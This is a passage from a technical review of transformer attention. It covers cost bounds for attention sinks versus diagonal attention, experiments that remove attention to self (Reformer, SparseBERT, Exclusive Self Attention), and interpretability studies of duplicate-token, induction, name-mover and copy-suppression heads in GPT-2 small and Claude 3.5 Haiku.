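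Their Theorem 7.1 covers a copying task in which the block must double the vector of each dormant token and add the preceding token's vector to each copy token. Copy tokens attend to the preceding token in both patterns, while dormant tokens attend to BOS in one and to themselves in the other. Heads that split their attention between BOS and the preceding token are common in trained models. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, respectively, 16, 13 and 21 percent of heads put at least 60 percent of their attention on the two combined and at least 10 percent on each.

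The input vectors are sums of a token vector and a position vector. Let C and D be the numbers of copy and dormant token types, m the smaller of the two, and r the number of dimensions that the position vectors span. The number γ measures how clearly one matrix can single out the preceding position, L limits the size of that matrix, and B measures how unevenly the position vectors are spread. There is a sink solution that costs at most

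(2κ/√d) [2Lr/γ + √(2D) (1 + 1/γ)] + (5 + 25C)(r + D) + 27C

and every diagonal solution costs at least

2√(2/3) κ √[m r (T − 1)(T − 2) / (dB)]

The sink needs smaller weights whenever the first expression is below the second. For d = 100, r = 80, C = D = 5, κ = 10, L = 1, γ = ½ and B = 3, the first expression is about 11,800, nearly all of it from the value, output and feed-forward weights. The second exceeds it once the sequence reaches about 630 tokens. For shorter sequences, the theorem does not establish which pattern needs smaller weights.

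The text length T appears explicitly only in the diagonal bound, and the proof shows why. A dormant token must score its own position at least κ higher than the previous one, while a copy token must score the previous position at least κ higher than its own. The part of the score that depends on the query's position is the same for both, so the difference must come from what each token type adds to the score of a given key position. The dormant query's score minus the copy query's score must therefore rise by at least 2κ from each key position to the next. With κ = 10 and 1,000 tokens, that is a total rise of about 20,000. With a sink, dormant tokens need a high score only for BOS.

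The sink's cost can still grow with T because r, L and γ can depend on T. Súkeník and colleagues construct position vectors for which the sink's cost grows only as ln T, while the cost of the lowest-cost diagonal solution grows in proportion to T. They also trained single blocks on the task with five token types of each kind, letting the number of position dimensions grow up to 100 and then keeping it fixed. The table gives the exponent p when cost grows as T^p.

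| Pattern | T below 100 | T above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Diagonal | 1.87 | 0.94 |

Above 100 tokens, doubling the length therefore raises the cost of a sink by about 6 percent and that of diagonal attention by about 92 percent. Súkeník and colleagues predicted exponents of 0 and 1 for this range and attribute the small deviations to finite sizes and a fixed number of training steps. They don't discuss the 1.87, which is compatible with a lower bound but doesn't follow from it.

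### Tokens that resemble each other

In Theorem 7.2, dormant tokens come in C groups. Each token's vector consists of a direction shared by its group and an individual part whose length is a fraction δ of the whole. A copy token collects the average of the earlier tokens in its group. The last fragment of a word, for example, might collect the fragments before it. The sink is cheaper if

12κC/√d + 5(r_η + C) < κ r_eff / (δ²√d)

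where r_η is the number of dimensions spanned by the individual parts and r_eff is roughly the number of dimensions in which members of the same group differ substantially.

The right-hand side comes from requiring self-scores to exceed other scores. By the formula for the sum of two margins, two tokens x and y from one group can each have a self-score at least κ above their score for the other only if (x − y)ᵀ W_QK (x − y) ≥ 2κ√d. The more alike the tokens are, the larger W_QK has to be, and halving δ quadruples the bound. A sink avoids this requirement because an idle token's scores don't have to distinguish it from other tokens in its group.

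With d = 768, κ = 10, C = 3 and r_η = r_eff = 20, the left side is about 128. The right side is about 722 for δ = 0.1 but only 29 for δ = 0.5. The theorem therefore favors the sink when δ is below about 0.24 and is inconclusive above that. In blocks trained on this task, the sink's cost did not depend on r_eff/δ², while the cost of diagonal attention rose with it.

Diagonal attention may have a lower cost than a sink when tokens differ clearly from their relatives and the update is useful. The head already needs an OV matrix to copy content to the copy tokens. With diagonal attention, the same matrix also updates the dormant tokens, and the feed-forward layer can be zero. In Súkeník and colleagues' constructions, the cost of this part of the block is at most 3(r_η + C) with diagonal attention and 5(r_η + C) with a sink. Wider vectors also favor diagonal attention, because the cost of attention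 falls as 1/√d and the cost of the other weights does not. But proving that diagonal attention has the lower cost would require a better lower bound on the sink's cost, which so far is only conjectured.

### How far the cost argument reaches

Both theorems compare the weights with the smallest penalty for two prescribed patterns, in a block with a single head and idealized hard attention. They don't show that training finds either solution. A real layer has many heads that can divide the work, and the prediction loss usually affects training more than the penalty on weights does.

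How strongly the penalty acts is uncertain. The rank of trained QK matrices gives some evidence, since a low nuclear norm tends to go with a low rank. Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of their sum, and found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 noticeably lowered this share in a language model with 125 million parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OLMo-2 models of about a billion parameters. At 0.1, the QK matrices remained close to full rank, and only a decay of 1.0 cut their rank by about half. A weak penalty could still decide between two solutions that predict equally well, but it is unlikely to outweigh even a modest gain in prediction. Training one model at several strengths of weight decay and counting both kinds of head would test the explanation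 directly.

Rotary position embedding is a more serious gap, because Llama and Gemma use it and both theorems assume fixed input vectors. Súkeník and colleagues sketch an extension but leave the proof open, since the same query and key matrices have to work after every rotation. The linear growth in Theorem 7.1 may not hold with rotary embedding. It arises because, with added position vectors, a token's content can raise the scores of particular positions but not of particular distances. A rotary head can give one type of token a higher score at distance 0 and another a higher score at distance 1, anywhere in the text, so no score has to grow with position.

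The theorems also don't explain why diagonal heads are about sixteen times as common in Gemma 7B as in Llama 3.1-8B. According to Theorem 7.2, diagonal attention is easier to achieve where r_eff/δ² is small, so one could estimate this ratio for groups of similar tokens in both models. If it were not clearly lower in Gemma, the difference would have to come from something other than the difficulty of telling similar tokens apart.

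## What happens when tokens cannot attend to themselves?

When a token attends to itself with weight a(i, i), the head adds a(i, i) W_OV x(i) to the residual stream. For a fixed weight, this term is a linear function of x(i) alone. Researchers have trained transformers without it, at first by forbidding tokens to attend to themselves and more recently by removing what such attention adds. Most of these models perform as well as standard ones or slightly better. These results don't show whether a standard model uses the term once it is trained.

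### What the rest of the network can replace

The residual stream already contains x(i), and a feed-forward layer can compute the transformed copy, W_OV x(i). The activation functions ReLU and GELU both satisfy f(t) − f(−t) = t, so a pair of neurons can pass on one number exactly. The OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 64, so 128 of the 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward layer would be enough to reproduce it. Doing this for all twelve heads would take half the layer's neurons.

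A feed-forward layer is an imperfect replacement for a token's attention to itself, because the weight a(i, i) depends on the scores of all visible positions, which the layer can't read. This hardly matters if the weight is always close to 1. But if it is 0.2 in one text and 0.7 in another, the layer has to infer the difference from the heads' output. The feed-forward layer also reads the residual stream only after the attention layer has written to it, so its neurons can't use the update they produce.

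### The Reformer's ban on attention to self

*Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) presents a model designed to make attention more efficient on long sequences. The model sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors probably land together, and each token attends only within its bucket. To make queries and keys comparable, the model computes both with the same matrix and then scales each key to length one. Before division by √d, a token's score for another position is |q(i)| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two tokens' queries. For the token itself the angle is zero, so its self-score is |q(i)|, and no other position can score higher.

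Suppose |q(i)| is 10 and 100 other tokens all lie at an angle of 60 degrees to it. Each of them scores 5, and 60 percent of the token's attention goes to itself. Kitaev and colleagues therefore prevent a token from attending to itself unless it has no other valid target, as with the first token in a sequence. To allow for this exception, they subtract 100,000 from the self-score instead of setting it to minus infinity. The token's weight on itself then rounds to zero if any other position is available, and is one otherwise.

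In three-layer models of text and images, this version performed no worse than regular attention, and on text it seemed to train slightly faster. The comparison changes the query and key matrices, the key lengths and the mask at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ban.

### Training with the diagonal masked

Later experiments kept separate query and key matrices and masked the diagonal, so that softmax divided all the attention among the other positions. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) pretrained and fine-tuned BERT-base this way in *SparseBERT*. In *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, Lee, Lee and Song (2021) did the same with small image classifiers trained from scratch. Sha, Song and colleagues (2022) tested the case closest to current language models in *Bird-Eye Transformers for Text Generation Models*. They used six-layer models that generate text from left to right,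 and masked the diagonal for every token except the first.

| Model and test | Standard | Diagonal masked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, language understanding (GLUE test average) | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| BERT-base, choosing a plausible continuation (SWAG) | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR100 accuracy | 73.81 | 74.34 |
| Image classifier, Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | 57.07 | 58.29 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 35.26 | 35.42 |
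| Language model, WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 24.27 | 24.05 |

The improvements are small but consistent across three kinds of model. Shi and colleagues also removed 128 random entries from the 128-by-128 attention matrix, as many as the diagonal contains. This lowered the GLUE average to 79.4 and the SWAG score to 81.6, so the diagonal mattered less than the same number of random entries. On one GLUE task, RTE, masking the diagonal lowered the score by 1.1 points on the development set but raised it by 1.0 on the test set, which gives an idea of the noise. Dropping the diagonal from eight sparse attention patterns changed the GLUE average by between −0.3 and +0.7.

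Shi and colleagues decided to test the diagonal after another experiment, in which they gave each head a learnable number between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions. The closer the number was to zero, the more it lowered that pair's score. After they trained these numbers together with BERT, the diagonal had the lowest values on average across the heads, and neighboring positions had the highest. They attribute the diagonal's low values to the residual connection. However, all twelve layers shared the same numbers, so a particular layer could still need the diagonal.

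Shi and colleagues also proved that transformers whose tokens cannot attend to themselves can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function for sequences of more than two tokens. Earlier proofs relied on tokens attending to themselves. The new construction instead shifts a token's value by the difference between the largest and smallest values among the other tokens, and repeats this over many layers until every input has a distinct code. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist in a deep enough network, but it doesn't limit how much deeper that network must be than one whose tokens can attend to themselves.

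Lee and colleagues combined the mask with a learned softmax temperature to concentrate each image patch's attention on a few others. On CIFAR100, the mask alone added 0.53 percentage points, the learned temperature alone 0.54, and both together 1.06, almost exactly the sum of the two. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains were 1.22 and 0.88 separately but only 1.43 together, which suggests that the effects partly overlap, although Lee and colleagues describe this as synergy. A fixed temperature of half the usual value gave 74.54% accuracy on CIFAR100, slightly more than the mask alone.

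Sha and colleagues' experiments matter most for language models, because a causal model has fewer ways to compensate. In BERT, a neighbor can attend to token i in one layer, and token i can attend to that neighbor in the next, which lets token i recover its own information. Under a causal mask, no earlier token can attend to token i. The six-layer models still improved slightly without the diagonal. In the standard version of their language model, tokens gave themselves 5 to 9 percent of their attention, depending on the layer, about three to five times as much as they gave the average earlier token.

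Sha and colleagues also trained models with every self-score multiplied by 0.2 or by 2. Multiplying by 0.2 helped a little less than masking. Doubling raised the perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.27 to 25.86, a far larger change than masking produced. Too much attention to self seems to do more harm than none. The multipliers have the opposite effect on negative self-scores, which rise when multiplied by 0.2 and fall when doubled. The self-score is the largest in its row in the Reformer, but not in general. Sha and colleagues expected it to be the largest because a token is most similar to itself, and Lee and colleagues argue similarly.

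### Exclusive Self Attention

Zhai studies the output of a head instead of its attention weights. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model described earlier, Zhai measured the cosine similarity between r(i), the weighted sum of values that a head computes for token i, and the token's own value v(i). The average similarity was high and tended to increase from layer to layer. Zhai calls this pattern the attention similarity bias and takes it as a sign that attention uses much of its capacity to transform single tokens.

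The attention output can resemble a token's own value vector because the token attends to itself, or because value vectors within a sequence tend to point in similar directions. The second reason can produce a high similarity without any attention to self, so the similarity does not measure how much a token attends to itself. Suppose all value vectors have length one, each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25, and a token spreads its attention evenly over many others but not itself. Averaging cancels the differences between the values and keeps what they share, so the output has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the token's own value. Moving 10 percent of the attention to the token itself raises this only to 0.64.

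Exclusive Self Attention (XSA) removes both sources. Each head computes its scores, weights and weighted sum as usual, and then subtracts the part of the sum that lies along the token's own value:

z(i) = r(i) − [r(i) · v(i)] v(i) / |v(i)|²

The result z(i) is perpendicular to v(i), and the head multiplies z(i) instead of r(i) by the output matrix. The change takes two lines of code and adds no parameters.

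### Why removing the component differs from masking

In the example from the first section, the last of three tokens gave weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 to positions 1, 2 and 3. Let the values be v(1) = (0.5, 1), v(2) = (−1, 1) and v(3) = (1, 0).

| Method | Total weight on positions 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.335 | (0.698, 0.335) |
| Delete the token's own term after softmax | 0.335 | (0.032, 0.335) |
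| XSA | 0.335 | (0, 0.335) |
| Mask the diagonal before softmax | 1 | (0.097, 1) |

Masking removes the self-score from the softmax, so the two earlier positions receive all the attention and contribute three times as much as before. XSA leaves the attention weights unchanged, so two thirds of the token's attention still goes to itself, but that share adds nothing to the output. XSA also removes the 0.032 that the earlier tokens contributed in the direction of v(3), so it differs from deleting only the token's own term.

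For any row with at least two positions, the XSA output is

z(i) = [1 − a(i, i)] P(i) r̄(i)

where r̄(i) is what the head would return with the diagonal masked, and P(i) is the projection that removes the component along v(i). *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which tries XSA in an image generator that applies the same layers repeatedly, contrasts this projection with gated attention, a design that multiplies each head's output by a single learned number. Gated attention can only change the length of the output, while XSA also changes its direction.

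The factor 1 − a(i, i) has the same form as the gate produced by an attention sink. It equals the logistic function of L(i, i) − s(i, i), so the self-score acts as a threshold for the combined scores of the other positions. Zhai describes XSA as an implicit attention sink. A sink on the first token has nearly the same score for every query, but a self-score depends on the token, so an XSA head can set a different threshold for each kind of token. In the terms of Súkeník and colleagues, XSA changes attention to self from a soft switch into a hard one. By contrast, masking the diagonal removes a place where an idle token's attention could go, leaving the first token as the main alternative.

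The projection also has drawbacks. In the first layer of a model with rotary position embedding, an earlier occurrence of the same token has exactly the same value vector, so XSA removes its contribution too. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so every attention head outputs zero for it.

### How much Exclusive Self Attention helps

Zhai trained standard and XSA models of three sizes on about 100 billion tokens of web text, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Zhai tuned the learning rate for the standard models and reused it for the XSA models, which, if anything, favors the standard models. The XSA models had lower training and validation loss at every size. The table gives the average score on eight tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. The last column, calculated from the individual results, leaves out BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

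| Parameters | Standard | XSA | Gain | Gain without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.22 | 53.48 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16 | 57.19 | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06 | 59.42 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

XSA did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage from a broad context, it gained 1.3 to 2.3 points at every model size. Zhai infers from the averages that the advantage grows with model size and will persist in larger models. But that trend depends on BoolQ, where XSA lost 3.2 points at the middle size and gained 3.9 at the largest. The standard models scored 61.1, 65.5 and 61.0 on BoolQ, in order of size, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Without BoolQ, the average gain is largest for the middle-sized model.

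At the middle size, XSA's advantage in loss was nearly the same at four learning rates. The advantage grew with sequence length in separate training runs at six lengths from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Zhai suspects that longer texts make context harder to model, so freeing attention for it helps more. The gate may be another reason, because irrelevant positions take more attention in total as a text gets longer, and XSA gives each token its own threshold against them. But XSA kept its advantage when Zhai added learned attention sinks to both kinds of model, which gave the standard model a dedicated place for unwanted attention. This suggests that the gate is not the whole explanation.

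Zhai did not compare XSA with masking the diagonal, with deleting only the token's own term, or with a simple gate. The gain could therefore come from removing the token's own value, from removing the part of the context that resembles it, or from the token-specific threshold. Zhai also doesn't report whether XSA models put less attention on the first token, which one would expect if the self-score took over the role of the sink's score.

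Others soon adopted the method. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of entries to a competition for compact language models, counts 571 submissions that used XSA and finds that XSA had one of the strongest associations with good results among the techniques of that phase. This is weak evidence about XSA itself, because the submissions that used it probably also differed from the others in other ways. *Parameter Golf* also attributes the benefit to fewer attention parameters, but XSA as Zhai defines it has as many parameters as standard attention.

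### Does a trained model rely on its diagonal?

The models in the masking experiments and in Zhai's were trained without attention to self from the start, so they could learn other ways to do its work. The feed-forward layers can apply the linear update, BERT can send information back through neighboring tokens, and idle heads can attend to the first token. Good results from such models show that attention to self is replaceable, but a standard model is trained with the diagonal available, and some of its heads may depend on it, such as those that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information from the residual stream.

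Kitaev and colleagues report an extreme case of weights that work only with the type of attention used in training. They trained one-layer models to repeat a sequence of 511 symbols. A model trained with hashed attention, using four rounds of sorting into buckets, was right 99.9 percent of the time. With full attention, the same weights were right 0.8 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among 127 symbols. A model trained with full attention solved the task perfectly. This switch changed much more than the diagonal, but it shows that successful retraining with a different type of attention can reveal little about how unchanged weights would perform with it.

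The closest thing to a test on an already trained model is *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026), which added XSA to a pretrained model that controls two robot arms folding clothes. The change at first made the loss much worse, but it recovered quickly with further training. The pretrained weights evidently depended on something that XSA removes. However, XSA also removes part of the context's contribution, so the initial damage can't be attributed solely to removing attention to self. Larchenko presents the work as an engineering case study with few ablations.

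No one appears to have published an experiment that removes the attention diagonal from a trained language model without changing the model's parameters. Masking the self-scores would be a poor way to do this because, like deleting a sink, it raises every other attention weight in the row, by a factor of 1 / (1 − a(i, i)). A token with 40 percent of its attention on itself would take in 1.7 times as much from the context, and one with 90 percent would take in ten times as much.

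A cleaner test would subtract a(i, i) W_OV x(i) from the head's output after softmax and leave the other attention weights unchanged. A second run could replace the term with its average over many tokens, to check whether it adds anything specific to the token or only a constant vector. Gemma 7B would be a good first model because heads with diagonal attention are relatively common in it. If subtracting the term left the predictions unchanged, those heads would be idle in the strict sense, like a head attending to a sink with a value of zero. If the predictions got worse, the term would be a useful linear update that a model retrained without attention to the current token has to compute elsewhere.

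## How do known circuits pick another token over the current one?

In an ordinary transformer, a token can attend to itself, so a head that reads from another position must give that position a higher score than the current one. Researchers have worked out how several trained heads do this, mostly in GPT-2 small and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An earlier copy of the current token is the hardest target, because whatever makes the copy a good match also makes the current token a good match for itself.

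### A duplicate-token head on a circle

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. In principle, two dimensions are enough to build one for a vocabulary of any size. In a vocabulary of n items, the query and key of item m are both the point at angle 2πm/n on the unit circle. The score between two tokens is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical tokens and lower for all others. A third dimension can give BOS a score of 1 − ε with every query, so that BOS scores higher than everything except an exact match. Multiplying all scores by a large enough constant concentrates the softmax weight on the highest score.

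If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, neighboring tokens have a cosine of about 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to 1, so neighbors can't be told apart. If the tokens instead point in random directions in a 64-dimensional head, a token's nearest neighbor has a cosine of only about 0.5 with it. Multiplying the cosines by 20 then gives identical tokens a score of 20 and different tokens at most about 10, so BOS can score 15, between the two.

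This design is flawed because the current token also matches itself exactly, so it ties with any earlier copy and always scores higher than BOS. The table gives the weights when BOS scores 15 and 200 unrelated tokens score 0. In the last two rows, the self-score has been lowered to 10.

| Earlier copy in the text | Self-score | Weight on the copy | Weight on BOS | Weight on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
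| No | 20 | – | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Yes | 20 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.498 |
| No | 10 | – | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Yes | 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

The head works as intended only if its self-score is well below the BOS score and the copy's score is above the BOS score. Changing the QK matrix alone can't achieve this, because every query gives the same score to two positions that hold the same vector, at least without rotary position embedding. The negative eigenvalues of L1H5 lower both scores together, which is why that head avoids earlier occurrences of a word as well as the word itself. The difference must come from position, such as a term that is lowest at distance zero, or from context that earlier layers have written into only one of the copies.

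### Trained heads that leave the tie in place

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "duplicate-token head". It identified L0H1 and L3H0 in GPT-2 small as such heads and L0H10 as a less precise one. On ordinary web text, L0H10 attends strongly to the current token, and when a name occurs twice it also attends to the earlier occurrence. L0H1 is the first-layer head in which Kamoda and colleagues saw a token put most of its attention weight on itself.

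Another first-layer head, L0H5, attends about equally to the current token and each earlier copy of it. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, an online analysis of these heads, gives the example of a token at position 500 with one copy at position 200. Each gets about half the attention. Their values contain the token's identity and position, so averaging them preserves the shared identity but gives a position of 350. The copy can be detected from this position, because the head would write position 500 if there were no earlier copy.

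This shift raises the activation of a neuron in the next feed-forward layer by about 1 when the identical tokens are on average 100 positions back. The analysis treats a normalization step as linear and does not establish whether later layers use the neuron, but it shows how a head can detect a duplicate without scoring it above the current token.

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) measured the split on sentences that repeat a word, such as "doctor". From the second occurrence, L0H1 put 0.478 of its attention on the first, and L0H5 put 0.452. Both are just under one half, as expected from a tie. From words that occurred only once, these heads put less than 0.01 on a random earlier position.

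Balogh also disputes that L3H0 is a duplicate-token head. In tests with new tokens, L3H0 attended to earlier positions every time, so Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends to everything before the current token. But this test may wrongly reject a duplicate-token head that works like the corrected design in the table. Balogh counts a false alarm whenever a new token puts more than 0.1 of its attention on the preceding text. If that text includes the first token, a duplicate-token head that uses the first token as a sink would fail, while L0H1 and L0H5 would pass because they attend to the current token when they find no copy.

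Balogh's other results fit this reading. L3H0 gave an earlier copy 0.277 of its attention and a random earlier position 0.005, which would be unexpected if it attended to all earlier tokens alike. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also labels L3H0 a duplicate-token head, based on eight of the ten features examined. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers extract automatically and label by what it responds to. But Balogh ranked L3H0 only 50th of 144 heads by attention to duplicates, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it among the top three. Measuring L3H0's attention to the first token and to the current token separately would help settle the question.

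The tie also affects how researchers search for such heads. The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, compares a head's attention with an ideal pattern and can optionally exclude the current token.

### Induction heads avoid the tie

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds the information that the previous token was A to the residual stream at B. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain this information.

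The current position's own key lacks that content, because a different token usually precedes the second A. Suppose the vector at each position contains t(i), which represents the token itself, and p(i), which represents the one before it, in separate dimensions. The induction head's scores, leaving out √d, are

s(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ M p(j)

where M compares the two kinds of vector. The self-score is t(i)ᵀ M p(i), which compares the token with its own predecessor. It is high only if a token immediately repeats, as in "very very". No positional penalty is necessary, and the head can use the first token as a sink when nothing matches.

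The QK matrix of such a head has M in one off-diagonal block and zeros elsewhere. Its symmetric part therefore accounts for exactly half of the matrix's sum of squared entries and has nonzero eigenvalues in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. This ideal induction head belongs to the "about equal" group in O'Desky's classification. Its self-scores are low because it reads the query and the key from different blocks of coordinates, and they would not show up as large negative eigenvalues.

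The previous-token head still has to score the preceding token above the current one, and it usually does this using position. Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 and L2H2 in GPT-2 small attend to the preceding token even in sequences of random tokens, where content is uninformative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts eight or nine strongly specialized previous-token heads in each of three open models with about a billion active parameters, compared with three or four in the induction circuit.

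Heads can also use a token's content to pick it over the current one. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt in which the narrator remembers enjoying visits to Aunt Sally. The prompt breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". At "Sally" in the prompt, the heads that bring in information from "Aunt" match a first name in the query with a title in the key. "Sally" is a name and not a title, so its query doesn't match its own key. At the second "Aunt", the query in the induction heads matches keys for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key at "Sally", in the 3 to 10 percent of heads that mattered most, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

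In a variant of this example, the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two contributions raise the attention score for "Sue". One pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and the other pairs the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. The current "Mary" may also get the second contribution, because it is part of such a name too, but it doesn't get the first. A head can therefore pick the intended target even when the current token's query and key are somewhat similar, if another term raises the target's score above the current token's.

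### Induction on rhymes

Some induction heads in the same model match tokens that are similar but not identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for viewing a head's attention across many texts, includes an example from a poem. At the end of "gleam", an induction head attends to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

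The head copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the matching in the QK matrix is fuzzy. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and corresponding items in two lists. Induction heads in the model's early layers mostly match literal tokens, and the looser matches appear in the middle layers. The usual induction score counts only literal repetition, so it misses the looser matches.

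If the head compared tokens directly, looser matching would worsen the tie with the current token, since a token resembles itself more than it resembles any rhyme. The rhyme head avoids this as a literal induction head does, by using a key that describes what came before a position. "Gleam" would match itself only if it were a line break after a rhyming word.

### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues found their duplicate-token heads while studying how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient of a gift. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". The model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's output score for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable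 as "John".

They traced the answer back to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Its main path has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads support them by attending to the token after the first "John".
2. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and pass this information on.
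3. Also at "to", three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its output score.

In the last step, the current token is not a name, so it matches the name movers' queries poorly. The harder choice is between "Mary" and "John", and the S-inhibition heads settle it by changing those queries. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the queries with their contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". "Mary" therefore wins at least partly because a competitor's score falls, just as position 1 won in the three-position example. The attention weights alone don't show whether the S-inhibition heads also change the score of "Mary".

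The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where it first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. The results roughly follow

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. T is defined in the same way for the identity of the name, and is 0 if the output comes from an unrelated name. When the two signals conflict, position prevails. With the right name but the wrong position, the measured logit difference was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding text at the start of the sentence made no difference.

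Wang and colleagues used the circuit's reliance on duplicates to design prompts that cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while adding one that repeats "John" lowered it to 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

Later work uses their map of the circuit as a reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces the original groups, including L3H0 among the duplicate-token heads. But Wang and colleagues had already found that the map was incomplete. The circuit alone reached 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09. When they removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent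 because other heads made up for the loss. They called several of these heads backup name movers and suspected that the model had learned them because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### A query for the next token

Two more heads in the circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the right answer, "Mary", and lower its output score. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they protect the model from overconfident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found a more general role for L10H7. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's output score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes the right answer, "war",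 more likely.

L10H7's query represents the token the model is about to predict, while its key represents the token at the key's own position. At "and", the query therefore matches the key at "love" rather than the one at "and". Induction heads also use different tokens for the query and key, but they do so by using the previous token for the key instead of the predicted token for the query.

GPT-2 uses one matrix both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that matched identical tokens could look like one that attends to predicted tokens. McDougall and colleagues tested for this using the head's weights. When they built queries from the vectors that represent predicted tokens, the highest-scoring key was that of the same token for 95.72 percent of the vocabulary. When they built queries from the representation of the current token, identical tokens ranked much lower.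 The high scores therefore depend more on the predicted token than on the token at the query position.

A token would match itself in L10H7 if the model predicted that it would repeat immediately, and attending to itself would then be useful because it would suppress the repetition. One theory from McDougall and colleagues is that such heads develop to counter this kind of repetition, since the current token tends to raise its own output score when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. But they also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which don't share the matrix, so this can't be the whole explanation.

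To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression accounts for, the researchers kept only its attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered the model's predictions of those tokens. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text. They caution that the weights give an idealized picture of the queries, which in real text depend on more than the predicted token.

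Copy suppression also explains part of how the model compensates when the name movers are removed. The name movers normally raise the prediction of "Mary", which makes L10H7 and L11H10 attend to that name and suppress it. Without the name movers, these two heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the compensation to this change. In the backup heads, by contrast, the name movers' output lowers attention to the copied name, so removing that output makes these heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it.

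Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active before the damage rather than switching on after it. They varied a signal's strength in steps from normal to fully reversed, instead of deleting it. In four larger models judging true and false statements, the contribution of most of the later parts they tested changed almost linearly with the signal's strength. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the same was true of seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, and all seven worked against the signal. This suggests that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model and that removing the signal only releases it. This near-linear pattern holds only within the range that activations naturally reach.

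Suppression takes different forms in two other studies. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppressing heads in small transformers that sort lists. These heads work in parallel with the copying head and cannot read its output, so they can't be correcting its prediction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a head that lowers the repeated name's logit as a model trains. The head is weak when the model performs below chance and becomes strong around the time performance recovers. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, replacing the head's output with an average reduced the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. Accuracy was still 0.777, so other parts of the model also contribute. Unlike L10H7 in the sentences about Mary and John, this head favors the right answer because it suppresses the wrong name.

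### Heads for agreement and disagreement

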